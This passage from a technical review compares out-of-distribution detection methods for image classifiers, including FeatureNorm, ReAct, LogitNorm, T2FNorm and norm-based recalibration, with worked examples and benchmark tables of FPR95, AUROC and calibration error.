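| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Shrunken LSUN | 71.17% | 25.50% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | SUN | 28.09% | 49.08% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Places | 41.78% | 61.87% |
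| VGG16, ImageNet | Textures | 23.53% | 36.45% |

FeatureNorm did better in nine of the eleven comparisons. EOOD's two wins were large and came from busy scenes on VGG11, where FeatureNorm is weakest. The ImageNet comparison is the fairest because both groups used PyTorch's pretrained VGG16. For CIFAR-10, each group trained its own networks. Yang and colleagues trained WRN28 for 100 epochs, and Yu and colleagues for 200. Differences between those networks could explain some of the gap.

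### Why the two methods choose different blocks in WRN28

NormRatio selects block 11 of WRN28, and the entropy ratio selects block 10. Yu and colleagues list 12 residual blocks, in three groups of four, and Yang and colleagues also count 12, starting from 1, so the numbering doesn't explain the difference. If both teams follow their stated numbering, the selected blocks are next to each other in the last group.

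The two networks had different training schedules, which could have shifted the best block. The statistics also differ, since FeatureNorm at block 11 depends only on that block's output, while conditional entropy at block 10 compares the outputs of blocks 9 and 10. Block 10 gave the best detection with conditional entropy, even though its NormRatio of 1.16, well below block 11's 1.36, would make it a poor choice by the norm criterion. A developer who changes the statistic should therefore select the block again.

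## Experiments that change the network or the score

Testing every block shows where a statistic works best, but not why the last block does worse. To find the cause, researchers have to change one factor, such as the order of layers or the training loss, and keep the rest fixed. Few published experiments fully isolate one factor, and even fewer compare several depths.

### The order of layers inside a block

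Yu and colleagues describe the layers inside ResNet18's residual blocks as running in the order convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU. In WRN28, the order is batch normalisation, ReLU, convolution. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with WRN28's order on CIFAR-10 and compared FeatureNorm's results on the two versions, averaged over five runs. Average AUROC rose from 94.36% to 95.92%. FPR95 changed as follows:

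| OOD dataset | Convolution, normalisation, ReLU | Normalisation, ReLU, convolution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.13% | 6.92% | −0.21 |
| Textures | 31.18% | 36.89% | +5.71 |
| Cropped LSUN | 0.07% | 0.50% | +0.43 |
| Shrunken LSUN | 27.08% | 17.93% | −9.15 |
| iSUN | 26.02% | 14.62% | −11.40 |
| Places365 | 62.54% | 49.30% | −13.24 |
| Average | 25.67% | 21.03% | −4.64 |

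The improvement came entirely from the datasets of busier scenes, where the average FPR95 fell from 38.55% to 27.28%. On the three datasets of simple images, the average rose from 12.79% to 14.77%.

In the preprint of their paper, Yu and colleagues blame batch normalisation. This layer subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated from familiar images, so its output can be large for unfamiliar ones. In the original order, the block adds that output to its input, which raises the norm, especially for busy images. The new order puts the convolution last, and because its filters respond weakly to unfamiliar images, the block adds less to its input.

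The published version still mentions batch normalisation but also stresses the sign of the values the block adds to its input. Adding ReLU outputs can't lower FeatureNorm because they are never negative, but adding a convolution's outputs can, because some may be negative. For example, suppose a block's input has activations of 2 and 1, with a norm of 2.24. Adding ReLU outputs of 1 and 0 raises the norm to 3.16, while adding convolution outputs of −1 and 0.5 lowers it to 1.80.

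These two arguments describe different blocks. In the preprint, the block adds the output of batch normalisation, which can be negative, while in the published paper it adds the output of a ReLU. The standard ResNet design applies its last ReLU after the addition, as the preprint's account implies, so the argument about signs may not apply to it. Larger norms would also have to grow more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones to harm detection.

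The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the new order moves both batch normalisation and the ReLU. It also changes what the skip connection carries, and the newly trained network learns different filters. A cleaner test would keep batch normalisation just before the addition and compare networks with and without a ReLU between those two steps.

The 25.67% for the original order is FeatureNorm's benchmark result, which comes from block seven. Yu and colleagues don't state which block they read in the reordered network, and they include no result for block eight, the last block, in the comparison. The comparison shows that layer order affects FeatureNorm, but not that the new order repairs the last block.

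The NormRatios from the block-selection experiments provide some indirect evidence about the order of layers. Among the six networks, only ResNet18 and ResNet50 had a ratio below 1 at the last block (0.97 and 0.93), and both use the original order. WRN28 had a ratio of 1.28, but it is also wider and deeper than ResNet18, so the order of its layers may not explain the difference.

### Normalisation with the wrong statistics

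The idea that batch normalisation causes large activations on unfamiliar images comes partly from Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, without changing the network's weights. For an activation *z*, batch normalisation computes

$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[z]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{in}}[z]+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean and variance come from the training images, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar images, but a mean of 4 on unfamiliar ones. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the unfamiliar activations have a mean of (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4 after normalisation. If the layer used the unfamiliar images' own statistics, the mean would be 0.

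Sun and colleagues found that, on familiar images, the units in the feature vector entering the classification layer all had about the same average activation. On photographs of unfamiliar plants, the averages varied widely, and a few were very high. When they recomputed the normalisation statistics on a batch of the unfamiliar images, this irregular pattern disappeared. The energy score's average AUROC over four OOD datasets rose from 86.17% to 97.11%.

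Since the weights stayed the same, the result is good evidence that mismatched statistics harm detection. Separate normalisation isn't a usable method, though, because it requires already knowing which images are unfamiliar. It could also inflate the AUROC, because familiar and unfamiliar images pass through differently normalised versions of the network, and any difference between the versions can help to tell the two groups apart.

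Batch normalisation also can't be the only cause. Sun and colleagues found irregular activations in networks that use group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, and in networks that use weight normalisation, which rescales weights instead of activations. Energy's average FPR95 was 58.41% with batch normalisation, 66.28% with group normalisation and 50.34% with weight normalisation. If mismatched batch statistics were the main problem, both alternatives should have lowered FPR95, unless other differences between the networks hid the benefit.

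### Clipping large activations

ReAct, the detector that Sun and colleagues built on these observations, limits every element of the feature vector to a maximum *c* before the classification layer:

$$\bar h = \min(h, c)$$

For example, suppose *c* is 1. If a familiar image produces activations of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, all three stay the same. If an unfamiliar image produces activations of 0.1, 3.5 and 0.2, they become 0.1, 1 and 0.2, and their sum falls from 3.8 to 1.3. The detector then computes energy from the logits that the clipped activations produce. The classifier can still use the original activations for images that the detector accepts, so clipping need not reduce accuracy.

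Sun and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. On average, clipping then reduces an activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is again its cumulative distribution function. With μ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the reduction is 0.04 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.20 for a standard deviation of 1. Activations that vary more therefore lose more. Sun and colleagues also show that the loss grows if the distribution has a long tail of high values, as they observed on unfamiliar images. They took this tail from measurements and did not explain why it arises.

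The clipping limit has to suit the network. For ResNet-50, it was the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images, a percentile chosen using images of random noise. Clipping there reduced average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. With the limit at the 99th percentile, FPR95 was 44.57%, and at the 65th it was 74.62%, which is worse than without clipping.

They also tried clipping at four depths. ResNets have four groups of blocks, and each row below gives the result of clipping only the output of one group. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

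| Where activations are clipped | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90.86 / 68.17 | 84.83 / 74.88 |
| Group 2 | 84.12 / 75.32 | 76.25 / 79.37 |
| Group 3 | 73.40 / 80.91 | 63.87 / 86.46 |
| Group 4, the end of the last block | 59.61 / 87.48 | 31.43 / 92.95 |
| No clipping | 71.93 / 82.82 | 58.41 / 86.17 |

Clipping reduced FPR95 only at the end of the last block. Sun and colleagues attribute this to early layers detecting edges and similar detail and responding much the same to familiar and unfamiliar images. The result is consistent with the claim that the last block has a fault specific to it. But every row uses the energy of the final logits, so the experiment doesn't test whether a detector should read an earlier block. Clipping an early group also alters the input to every later layer, which could harm detection even if the early activations were abnormal.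 The four groups of ResNet18 end at blocks two, four, six and eight, so the experiment skips block seven, as Park and colleagues' measurements did.

ReAct's failures on other networks are harder to explain. Yu and colleagues found that it raised average FPR95 on WRN28 from 28.65% to 86.22%. Its AUROC on house numbers was 39.94%, meaning that they tended to score as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. One possible reason is that familiar images also produce large activations in WRN28, so clipping removes the evidence that they are familiar. Results conflict even for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where Sun and colleagues found that clipping reduced average FPR95 from 35.60% to 32.91%, while Yu and colleagues found that it increased FPR95 from 29.66% to 34.47%. Outsized activations on unfamiliar images therefore aren't a general explanation for weak last blocks.

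### A better statistic at the same layer

ReAct changes the activations before computing a score, while Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm changes only the score. The norm divides by the number of active units, a step that follows from the hidden classifier behind their theorem. Training raises the activations that count for a class and lowers those that count against it. However, a ReLU turns both −0.1 and −5 into zero, so the sum of activations can't show how far below zero an image pushed the units. The number of inactive units recovers part of that information.

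When Park and colleagues removed the division, leaving a plain sum, average FPR95 rose from 30.10% to 43.00% with a CIFAR-10 network and from 31.59% to 95.22% with an ImageNet network. The ImageNet result is about the level of random scores. Someone who tested only the plain sum might conclude that the last layer of that network holds almost no useful signal. A developer can therefore sometimes fix a poor result at the last block by changing the statistic, without moving to another block.

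The size of this effect may differ in an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. Park and colleagues trained their ImageNet network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together, and added the classification layer afterwards. Such losses usually compare the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths, which may explain why the plain sum did so badly. In ResNet-18 networks with last layers of 8 to 4,096 units, the negative-aware norm tended to improve with width and was less sensitive to it than the plain sum.

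*Mahalanobis++* also changes the score, but to correct the opposite fault. In a SwinV2 transformer, the ordinary Mahalanobis score depended strongly on the length of the feature vector, and it rated unfamiliar images with short vectors as familiar. Normalising the vectors before measuring the distance reduced this dependence and greatly improved detection.

### What the labels contribute

If the pressure to predict the correct class causes the last block's behaviour, changing the labels should change it. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five labelling schemes and used the sum of the last hidden layer's activations to detect unfamiliar images:

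| Labels | Separates unfamiliar images from training images | Similar result on new familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| The ten real classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image | Yes | No |
| A separate class for each image and its altered copies (self-supervision) | Yes | Yes |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| One class for all images | No | Yes, but there is little detection to carry over |

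Detection by norm improved only when the network distinguished between classes. Random labels were enough to give training images larger norms than unfamiliar images, but the difference extended to new images from the training distribution only when the images within each class were related.

This partly fits the cross-entropy argument of Yu and colleagues. When every image has the same label, the task is trivial and training doesn't push the network to develop class-specific responses. With several classes, training raises the feature norms of the training images. The experiment therefore explains why familiar images get large norms, but not why unfamiliar images sometimes do too.

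The random-label result also suggests a problem with NormRatio, which uses training images to represent familiar data. A network that has memorised its training images can respond strongly to them and weakly to everything else, including new images of familiar objects, so NormRatio could be high at a block that is useless in deployment. Random labels are an extreme case, but ordinary networks also memorise to some extent. This is another reason to compute the ratio on held-out images.

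Park and colleagues also measured how varied the on-off pattern of each unit was. If *q* is the share of familiar images that activate a unit, the unit's entropy is

$$H = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

A unit that responds to half of the images has an entropy of 0.69, one that responds to 90% has 0.33, and one that responds to every image has 0. Across the four schemes with several classes, detection improved as average entropy rose. With one class for all images, detection and average entropy had no consistent relationship.

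They compared layers at different depths only in the networks trained on the real classes and with self-supervision. In both networks, entropy grew more during training in the deeper layers, which also had higher AUROC. They used the other three schemes to study only the last hidden layer, so the label experiments don't show whether random or missing class structure would change which block works best.

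### Losses that limit the norm

Changing the loss tests the cross-entropy argument more directly. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, plotted the average length of the logit vector during training. With cross-entropy, it grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which the network never saw in training. The argument lacked this evidence about unfamiliar images, since the loss is computed only on training images. However, they measured the logits, whose length also depends on the class weights.

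Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector *f* by its length and by a constant τ before computing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

Here *y* is the correct class. Doubling all the logits now leaves the loss unchanged, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The constant τ sets how certain a prediction can become. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can't fall below about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues therefore use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

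"Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization" changed only the loss and kept the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. On a 40-layer wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 49.52% to 15.65%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 79.82% to 58.49%, with almost no change on Places365 (from 81.09% to 80.20%). The comparison uses only the final output, so it doesn't show how the new loss affects earlier blocks.

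In 2024, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, moved the normalisation from the logits to the feature vector. During training, their method scales each feature vector *h* to a fixed length before the classification layer:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\tau\lVert h\rVert}$$

During training, normalising each vector and dividing it by τ = 0.1 gives it a length of 10. The detector skips the normalisation and only divides by τ, so differences in length can affect the score. When Regmi and colleagues kept the normalisation during detection, average FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 19.7% to 48.66%.

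They also measured the length of the feature vector under all three losses, which gives direct evidence about the output of the last block:

| Training loss | Average length, familiar images | Average length, unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

The results are averages over five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, the last block's output vectors had nearly the same average length for familiar and unfamiliar images. T2FNorm, which removes the incentive for long vectors, shortened both, but those of unfamiliar images far more. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, at 94.79% with cross-entropy and 94.94% with T2FNorm. A weak signal in the length of the last block's output is therefore not an inevitable result of its depth or of the ResNet design.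 Of these experiments, this one best supports the view that ordinary cross-entropy training contributes to the weak signal, although it doesn't show that the incentive for long vectors affects only the last block.

The benefit of changing the loss depends on the score. Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm also improves detection with the energy score, but Regmi and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three architectures, the energy score's FPR95 was 34.5% after cross-entropy training, 55.3% after LogitNorm and 20.1% after T2FNorm. Regmi and colleagues observed that LogitNorm leaves the class weights small and similar to one another, which they argue lets irrelevant features affect the output.

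T2FNorm's main experiments measure the final feature vector and the logits but no earlier blocks, so they don't show whether the penultimate block would keep its advantage once the last block separates the images well. Measuring FeatureNorm at blocks seven and eight after training with each loss would test this. If the advantage disappeared, a developer who can retrain the network might not need to choose an earlier block.

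### Training that controls collapse

Another way to change the end of the network is to control neural collapse, the tendency of late layers to give all images of a class nearly the same features. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* compares two depths, the encoder and the projector placed after it. In the network described earlier, a measure of the spread within classes was 3.794 in the encoder and 0.088 in the more collapsed projector. The projector had the lower detection error on seven of eight OOD datasets, but by widely varying margins. On CIFAR-100, the error was 26.45% for the projector and 98.98% for the encoder, while on aircraft both were about 99%. The exception was pets, where the error was 96.05% for the projector and 86.48% for the encoder.

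These results don't show that collapse caused the projector's advantage, because the projector also differs from the encoder in position and design. They compare only the encoder and the projector, which an ordinary ResNet doesn't have, so they don't show how detection changes across the blocks inside the encoder.

Comparing the same position in two versions of the network avoids some of these problems, at least for transfer learning. One version has a classification layer fixed in the regular arrangement that collapse produces, and the other has a trainable one. In the projector, the version with less collapse had the lower average transfer error, 66.36% compared with 84.37%. In the encoder, the version with the trainable layer was more collapsed, with a spread within classes of 2.175 compared with 3.794, but it had the lower transfer error, 41.85% compared with 57.42%. The amount of collapse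 therefore doesn't determine by itself how useful a layer's features are for new classes, so a developer can't choose a layer on that basis alone.

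## Using an earlier block's norm to recalibrate the output

Changing the training loss requires retraining the network, but a developer can also correct the output of a trained network. Yu and colleagues keep the network's logits but replace the last block's norm with the norm of the block that NormRatio selects, then compute the usual scores, such as energy.

### An input-specific temperature

In the logit formula, the length of the feature vector is a factor shared by every class. Let *n*(*x*) be the selected block's norm for an image *x*. If the classification layer has no bias term, replacing ‖*f*‖ with *n*(*x*) gives

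$$v_i' = n(x)\,\lVert W_i\rVert\cos\theta_i = \frac{v_i}{T(x)}, \qquad T(x) = \frac{\lVert f\rVert}{n(x)}$$

The replacement therefore divides all of an image's logits by a single number, the temperature *T*(*x*). ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature, but uses the same one for every image. *T*(*x*) is high when the selected block responds weakly compared with the last block. A high temperature moves the logits closer together and lowers the top probability. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

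Suppose the last block gives a familiar image and an unfamiliar image the same norm of 10. The familiar image has logits of 6 and −2, so its top probability is 0.9997. The unfamiliar image has logits of 5 and 1, so its top probability is 0.98. In the selected earlier block, the familiar image has a norm of 10 and the unfamiliar image has a norm of 4. Each image's temperature is its last-block norm divided by its selected-block norm, which is 10/10 = 1 for the familiar image and 10/4 = 2.5 for the unfamiliar one. Dividing the logits by these temperatures leaves the familiar image's logits unchanged but reduces the unfamiliar image's to 2 and 0.4, which lowers its top probability to 0.83. The gap between the two images' negative energies grows from 0.98 to 3.82.

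The correction can also make detection worse. If the unfamiliar image were a busy scene with a norm of 15 at the selected block, its logits would become 7.5 and 1.5, and its negative energy would rise from 5.02 to 7.50, above the familiar image's 6.00.

### Scaling and bias

Yu and colleagues describe the replacement in words but give no formula for it in the paper or its supplement, so it is unclear which norm goes into the logits, how to scale it and what happens to the bias.

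The scale matters because FeatureNorm and the length of the feature vector measure different things. Suppose a block has 512 channels of 4 × 4 positions and every activation is 0.5. Each channel's norm is 2, so FeatureNorm is 2. The pooled vector holds 512 values of 0.5, so its length is 11.3. Replacing the vector's length with FeatureNorm would divide every logit by 5.7, even if the two blocks had identical activations. A developer could avoid this by rescaling the selected block's norm so that the temperature averages 1 on familiar images.

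A constant factor like this can change how energy ranks the images, because negative energy is close to the top logit when the logits are large and far apart, but depends mostly on their average when they are all near zero. ODIN is less sensitive to the factor. With a temperature of 1000, its softmax probability depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit, so multiplying every logit by the same constant hardly changes the ranking. The ODIN results therefore depend least on the missing scaling rule.

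Scaling the logits before adding the biases can change the predicted class. Suppose the products of the weights and the feature vector are 4.0 and 3.8, and the biases are 0 and 0.1. The logits are 4.0 and 3.9, so the network predicts the first class. If the method divides only the products by a temperature of 4 and then adds the biases, the logits become 1.00 and 1.05, so the prediction switches to the second class. Dividing the complete logits would keep the original prediction. Yu and colleagues write their logits without a bias, but classification layers usually have one. Anyone reimplementing the method should check these choices against Yu and colleagues' released code.

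### Results on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues tested the replacement with three scores on three networks. Each cell shows FPR95, then AUROC, both averaged over six OOD datasets and five training runs.

| Network | Score | Original norm | Selected block's norm | Change in FPR95 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Maximum softmax probability | 50.63 / 91.91 | 35.56 / 94.66 | −15.07 |
| ResNet18 | ODIN | 29.14 / 94.02 | 15.99 / 97.03 | −13.15 |
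| ResNet18 | Energy | 29.66 / 94.10 | 17.59 / 96.69 | −12.07 |
| WRN28 | Maximum softmax probability | 41.49 / 91.84 | 38.38 / 93.59 | −3.11 |
| WRN28 | ODIN | 29.22 / 90.95 | 23.71 / 94.75 | −5.51 |
| WRN28 | Energy | 28.65 / 91.99 | 24.01 / 94.87 | −4.64 |
| VGG11 | Maximum softmax probability | 64.77 / 88.73 | 56.57 / 90.55 | −8.20 |
| VGG11 | ODIN | 47.52 / 91.56 | 35.62 / 93.50 | −11.90 |
| VGG11 | Energy | 46.46 / 91.67 | 35.42 / 93.58 | −11.04 |

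Both measures improved in all nine cases. Corrected ODIN also has the lowest average FPR95 that Yu and colleagues report for ResNet18, at 15.99%.

WRN28 improved least. The NormRatios of its last block and its selected block were closer together than in the other two networks, so there was less to correct by replacing the norm.

Yu and colleagues didn't report results for the replacement on ImageNet. ResNet50 would be the natural network to try it on, because NormRatio selects an earlier block in that network and FeatureNorm alone did worse than ReAct there.

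### Corrected energy and FeatureNorm alone

The corrected score is more complicated than FeatureNorm, so it is useful only if it detects more OOD images. The table below compares average FPR95 values. The last column averages the better result from plain energy or FeatureNorm on each OOD dataset. No real detector could choose between them this way, because it would have to know which dataset an image came from.

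| Network | Energy | FeatureNorm | Corrected energy | Better of energy and FeatureNorm on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 29.66% | 25.67% | 17.59% | 21.95% |
| VGG11 | 46.46% | 39.34% | 35.42% | 32.82% |
| WRN28 | 28.65% | 13.53% | 24.01% | 11.93% |

On ResNet18, corrected energy was better than this hypothetical choice. The selected block's norm and the direction of the feature vector must therefore fail on different images, so combining them detects images that either alone would miss. On WRN28, the combination was much worse than the norm alone.

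When one logit is far above the rest, corrected negative energy is approximately

$$-E'(x) \approx n(x)\,\max_i\,\lVert W_i\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

The score is then the selected norm multiplied by a term that depends only on direction. If the directional term ranks images badly, the score can rank them wrongly even when the norm ranks them correctly. Suppose a familiar image has a norm of 10 and a directional term of 0.6, while an unfamiliar image has a norm of 9 and a directional term of 0.8. Their scores are 6.0 and 7.2, so the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher.

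The AUROCs of the separate scores fit this account. Energy and FeatureNorm were about equally good on ResNet18 and on VGG11, and the combination was better than both. On WRN28, FeatureNorm was far better than energy, and the combination scored between them. Three networks are too few to establish a rule. Yu and colleagues also give only averages for the corrected scores, so readers can't tell whether the gains came from simple images or busy scenes.

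A developer without OOD images can't tell in advance which case applies. Testing both scores on held-out ID images and their jigsaws might help, but the test could favour FeatureNorm, because the method has used jigsaws to choose the block where FeatureNorm best separates them from ID images.

### Is the last block's norm to blame?

Yu and colleagues conclude from these gains that the overconfident last block limits how well the network detects out-of-distribution inputs. However, the replacement both removes the last block's norm and adds information from another block, and either change could improve the score.

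Scaling every feature vector to the same length would remove the last block's norm without adding the earlier block's. If that alone brought most of the improvement, the last block's norm would be harming detection, whereas if it brought little, most of the benefit would come from the earlier block's norm. The second outcome is plausible for ResNet18, because Regmi and colleagues found that cross-entropy training left familiar and unfamiliar images with feature vectors of nearly the same average length. Such a norm is a weak signal, but it doesn't necessarily mislead the detector.

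*Exploring using jigsaw puzzles for out of distribution detection* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, makes the correction during training. The network learns to produce logit vectors with a relatively small norm for jigsaws, so the norm doesn't need to be replaced afterwards. This method can't correct a network that someone else has already trained.

### Correcting a distance with a norm from the same layer

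Park and colleagues improve a score with a norm without moving to another layer. They take a distance score *d* and divide it by the negative-aware norm of the last hidden layer:

$$d'(x) = \frac{d(x)}{\lVert a(x)\rVert_{\mathrm{NAN}}}$$

Dividing the distance by the norm gives unfamiliar images higher scores, because they tend to have large distances and small norms. For example, two images at a distance of 0.8 with norms of 2 and 1 get corrected distances of 0.4 and 0.8. The division adds information to the nearest-neighbour score, which otherwise ignores the size of the activations.

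Park and colleagues tested this on their ImageNet network with two distance scores, nearest-neighbour distance and SSD. SSD clusters the training features without using labels and measures a Mahalanobis distance to the clusters.

| Score on ImageNet | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 44.38% | 90.27% |
| Nearest neighbours, divided by the norm | 29.26% | 92.99% |
| SSD | 42.92% | 90.95% |
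| SSD, divided by the norm | 27.51% | 93.42% |
| Negative-aware norm alone | 31.59% | 92.32% |

The division cut the FPR95 of both distances by about 15 points. But the norm alone reached 31.59%, so including the nearest-neighbour distance lowered FPR95 by only 2.33 points more, and including SSD lowered it by 4.08. Clipping the activations with ReAct lowered FPR95 further, to 24.94% with nearest neighbours and 24.57% with SSD.

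On CIFAR-10, dividing by the norm reduced average FPR95 from 27.0% to 25.1% with nearest neighbours and from 29.9% to 24.3% with SSD. The norm alone had an average of 30.1%. Dividing can make detection worse on datasets where the norm itself is weak. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without labels, the norm had an FPR95 of 22.0% on house numbers, and dividing by it raised the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 from 3.0% to 8.8%.

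Park and colleagues also tested networks trained on a single class, where every other class counts as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 92.1% to 94.3% with nearest neighbours and from 91.1% to 94.3% with SSD.

These results show that combining size with direction or distance can help even when both come from the last layer, so part of the gain Yu and colleagues found might be available without an earlier block. Dividing the same network's distances by block seven's norm and, separately, by block eight's would show how much the choice of block adds.

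### Ranking and calibration

Yu and colleagues call replacing the norm "output calibration," and Park and colleagues write that they recalibrate distances. Neither group measures calibration in the usual sense, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and accuracy. That sense doesn't apply to distances, which aren't probabilities. For the replaced norm, Yu and colleagues report only AUROC and FPR95, which depend on how the scores rank images.

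The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by their top probability and compares each bin's average probability with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average probability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average probability of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.55. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

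Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration. With ten classes and a temperature of 1000, ODIN's top probability is close to 0.1 for every image. If the top logit is 10 above the average logit, the probability is about 0.101. These probabilities are not useful estimates of accuracy, but their tiny differences can still rank images well. Conversely, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives a probability of 0.9 has no calibration error, but its probabilities can't rank images.

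Replacing the norm could worsen calibration on familiar images. The ResNet18 networks of Yu and colleagues classified 94.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly on average. If the new norm were much smaller than the old one, a network's confidence would fall on all images while its accuracy stayed the same. Familiar images with little detail are particularly at risk because Yu and colleagues found that they get low norms. For example, the network would become less confident about a plane photographed against a plain sky, even if it classified the image correctly.

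A classifier can't be perfectly calibrated on images of unseen classes. None of its labels is correct, so its accuracy is zero, but with ten classes its top probability is at least 0.1.

### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a trained network's probabilities, divides every image's logits by the same constant *T*. Developers choose the *T* that makes the correct labels of held-out familiar images most likely, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods they tested, and often the most effective. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant that fits a separate temperature for each class.

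A shared temperature can't correct one image more than another. With *T* = 2, the familiar image in the earlier example has scaled logits of 3 and −1 and a top probability of 0.98. The unfamiliar image has scaled logits of 2.5 and 0.5 and a top probability of 0.88. Both probabilities are lower than without scaling, but their order is the same. With two classes, a shared temperature never changes the order, because the top probability depends only on the difference between the logits.

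With more than two classes, a shared temperature can change how images rank by top probability. An image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.79, while one with logits of 1, 0 and −10 has 0.73. At a temperature of 10, these probabilities become 0.38 and 0.45. The second image's third class hardly affects its top probability at a temperature of 1, but its very low logit matters at 10. ODIN's temperature can therefore affect detection even though it is the same for every image.

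### Density-aware calibration

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) proposed density-aware calibration in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*. The method uses evidence from hidden layers to vary the temperature between images, while still aiming at calibrated probabilities. They were responding to earlier evidence that standard calibration methods fail when the data change, with errors up to ten times as large as on familiar data.

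At each chosen layer *l*, the method pools the feature map, scales the vector to length one and measures the distance $s_l$ to the *k*-th nearest training vector, as the nearest-neighbour score does at the last block. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

Suppose the method reads two layers, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant $w_0$ of 0.5. An image with distances of 0.2 and 0.3 has a temperature of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. With logits of 5 and 1, its top probability is 0.97. Another image with the same logits but distances of 0.6 and 0.8 has a temperature of 2.5 and a top probability of 0.83.

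Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on held-out familiar images by minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. They allow only positive weights, because a negative one would raise the confidence of outliers. The method needs no OOD images. It relies on the network making more mistakes on familiar images in sparse regions, and on this pattern continuing for images further away.

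This method differs from Yu and colleagues' replacement in two ways. Its distances don't depend on the size of the activations, whereas FeatureNorm uses only that size. It is also fitted by comparing probabilities with labels, so it is designed for calibration. Its output can then go through an ordinary calibration method such as temperature scaling.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on clean images and on images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Corrupted images still have correct labels, so calibration can be measured on them. The table gives the average expected calibration error in percentage points. The last three networks had extra training on very large image collections.

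| Network | Training data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Density-aware and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 19.05 | 6.25 | 5.66 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 | 19.26 | 5.21 | 4.59 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 16.44 | 11.37 | 10.66 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-100 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
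| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 |
| Xception | ImageNet | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 |
| BiT-M | ImageNet | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ImageNet | 15.44 | 8.03 | 7.32 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

Ordinary temperature scaling brought most of the improvement. Adding the hidden layers reduced the error further in all twelve networks, by between 0.02 points for Xception and 5.05 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. ViT-B was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling made its calibration slightly worse, and adding the hidden layers only returned it to about its original level.

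Tomani and colleagues also combined their method with four other calibration methods. Using the hidden layers lowered the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and method. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with a method called DIA, where the error rose from 11.02 to 15.01.

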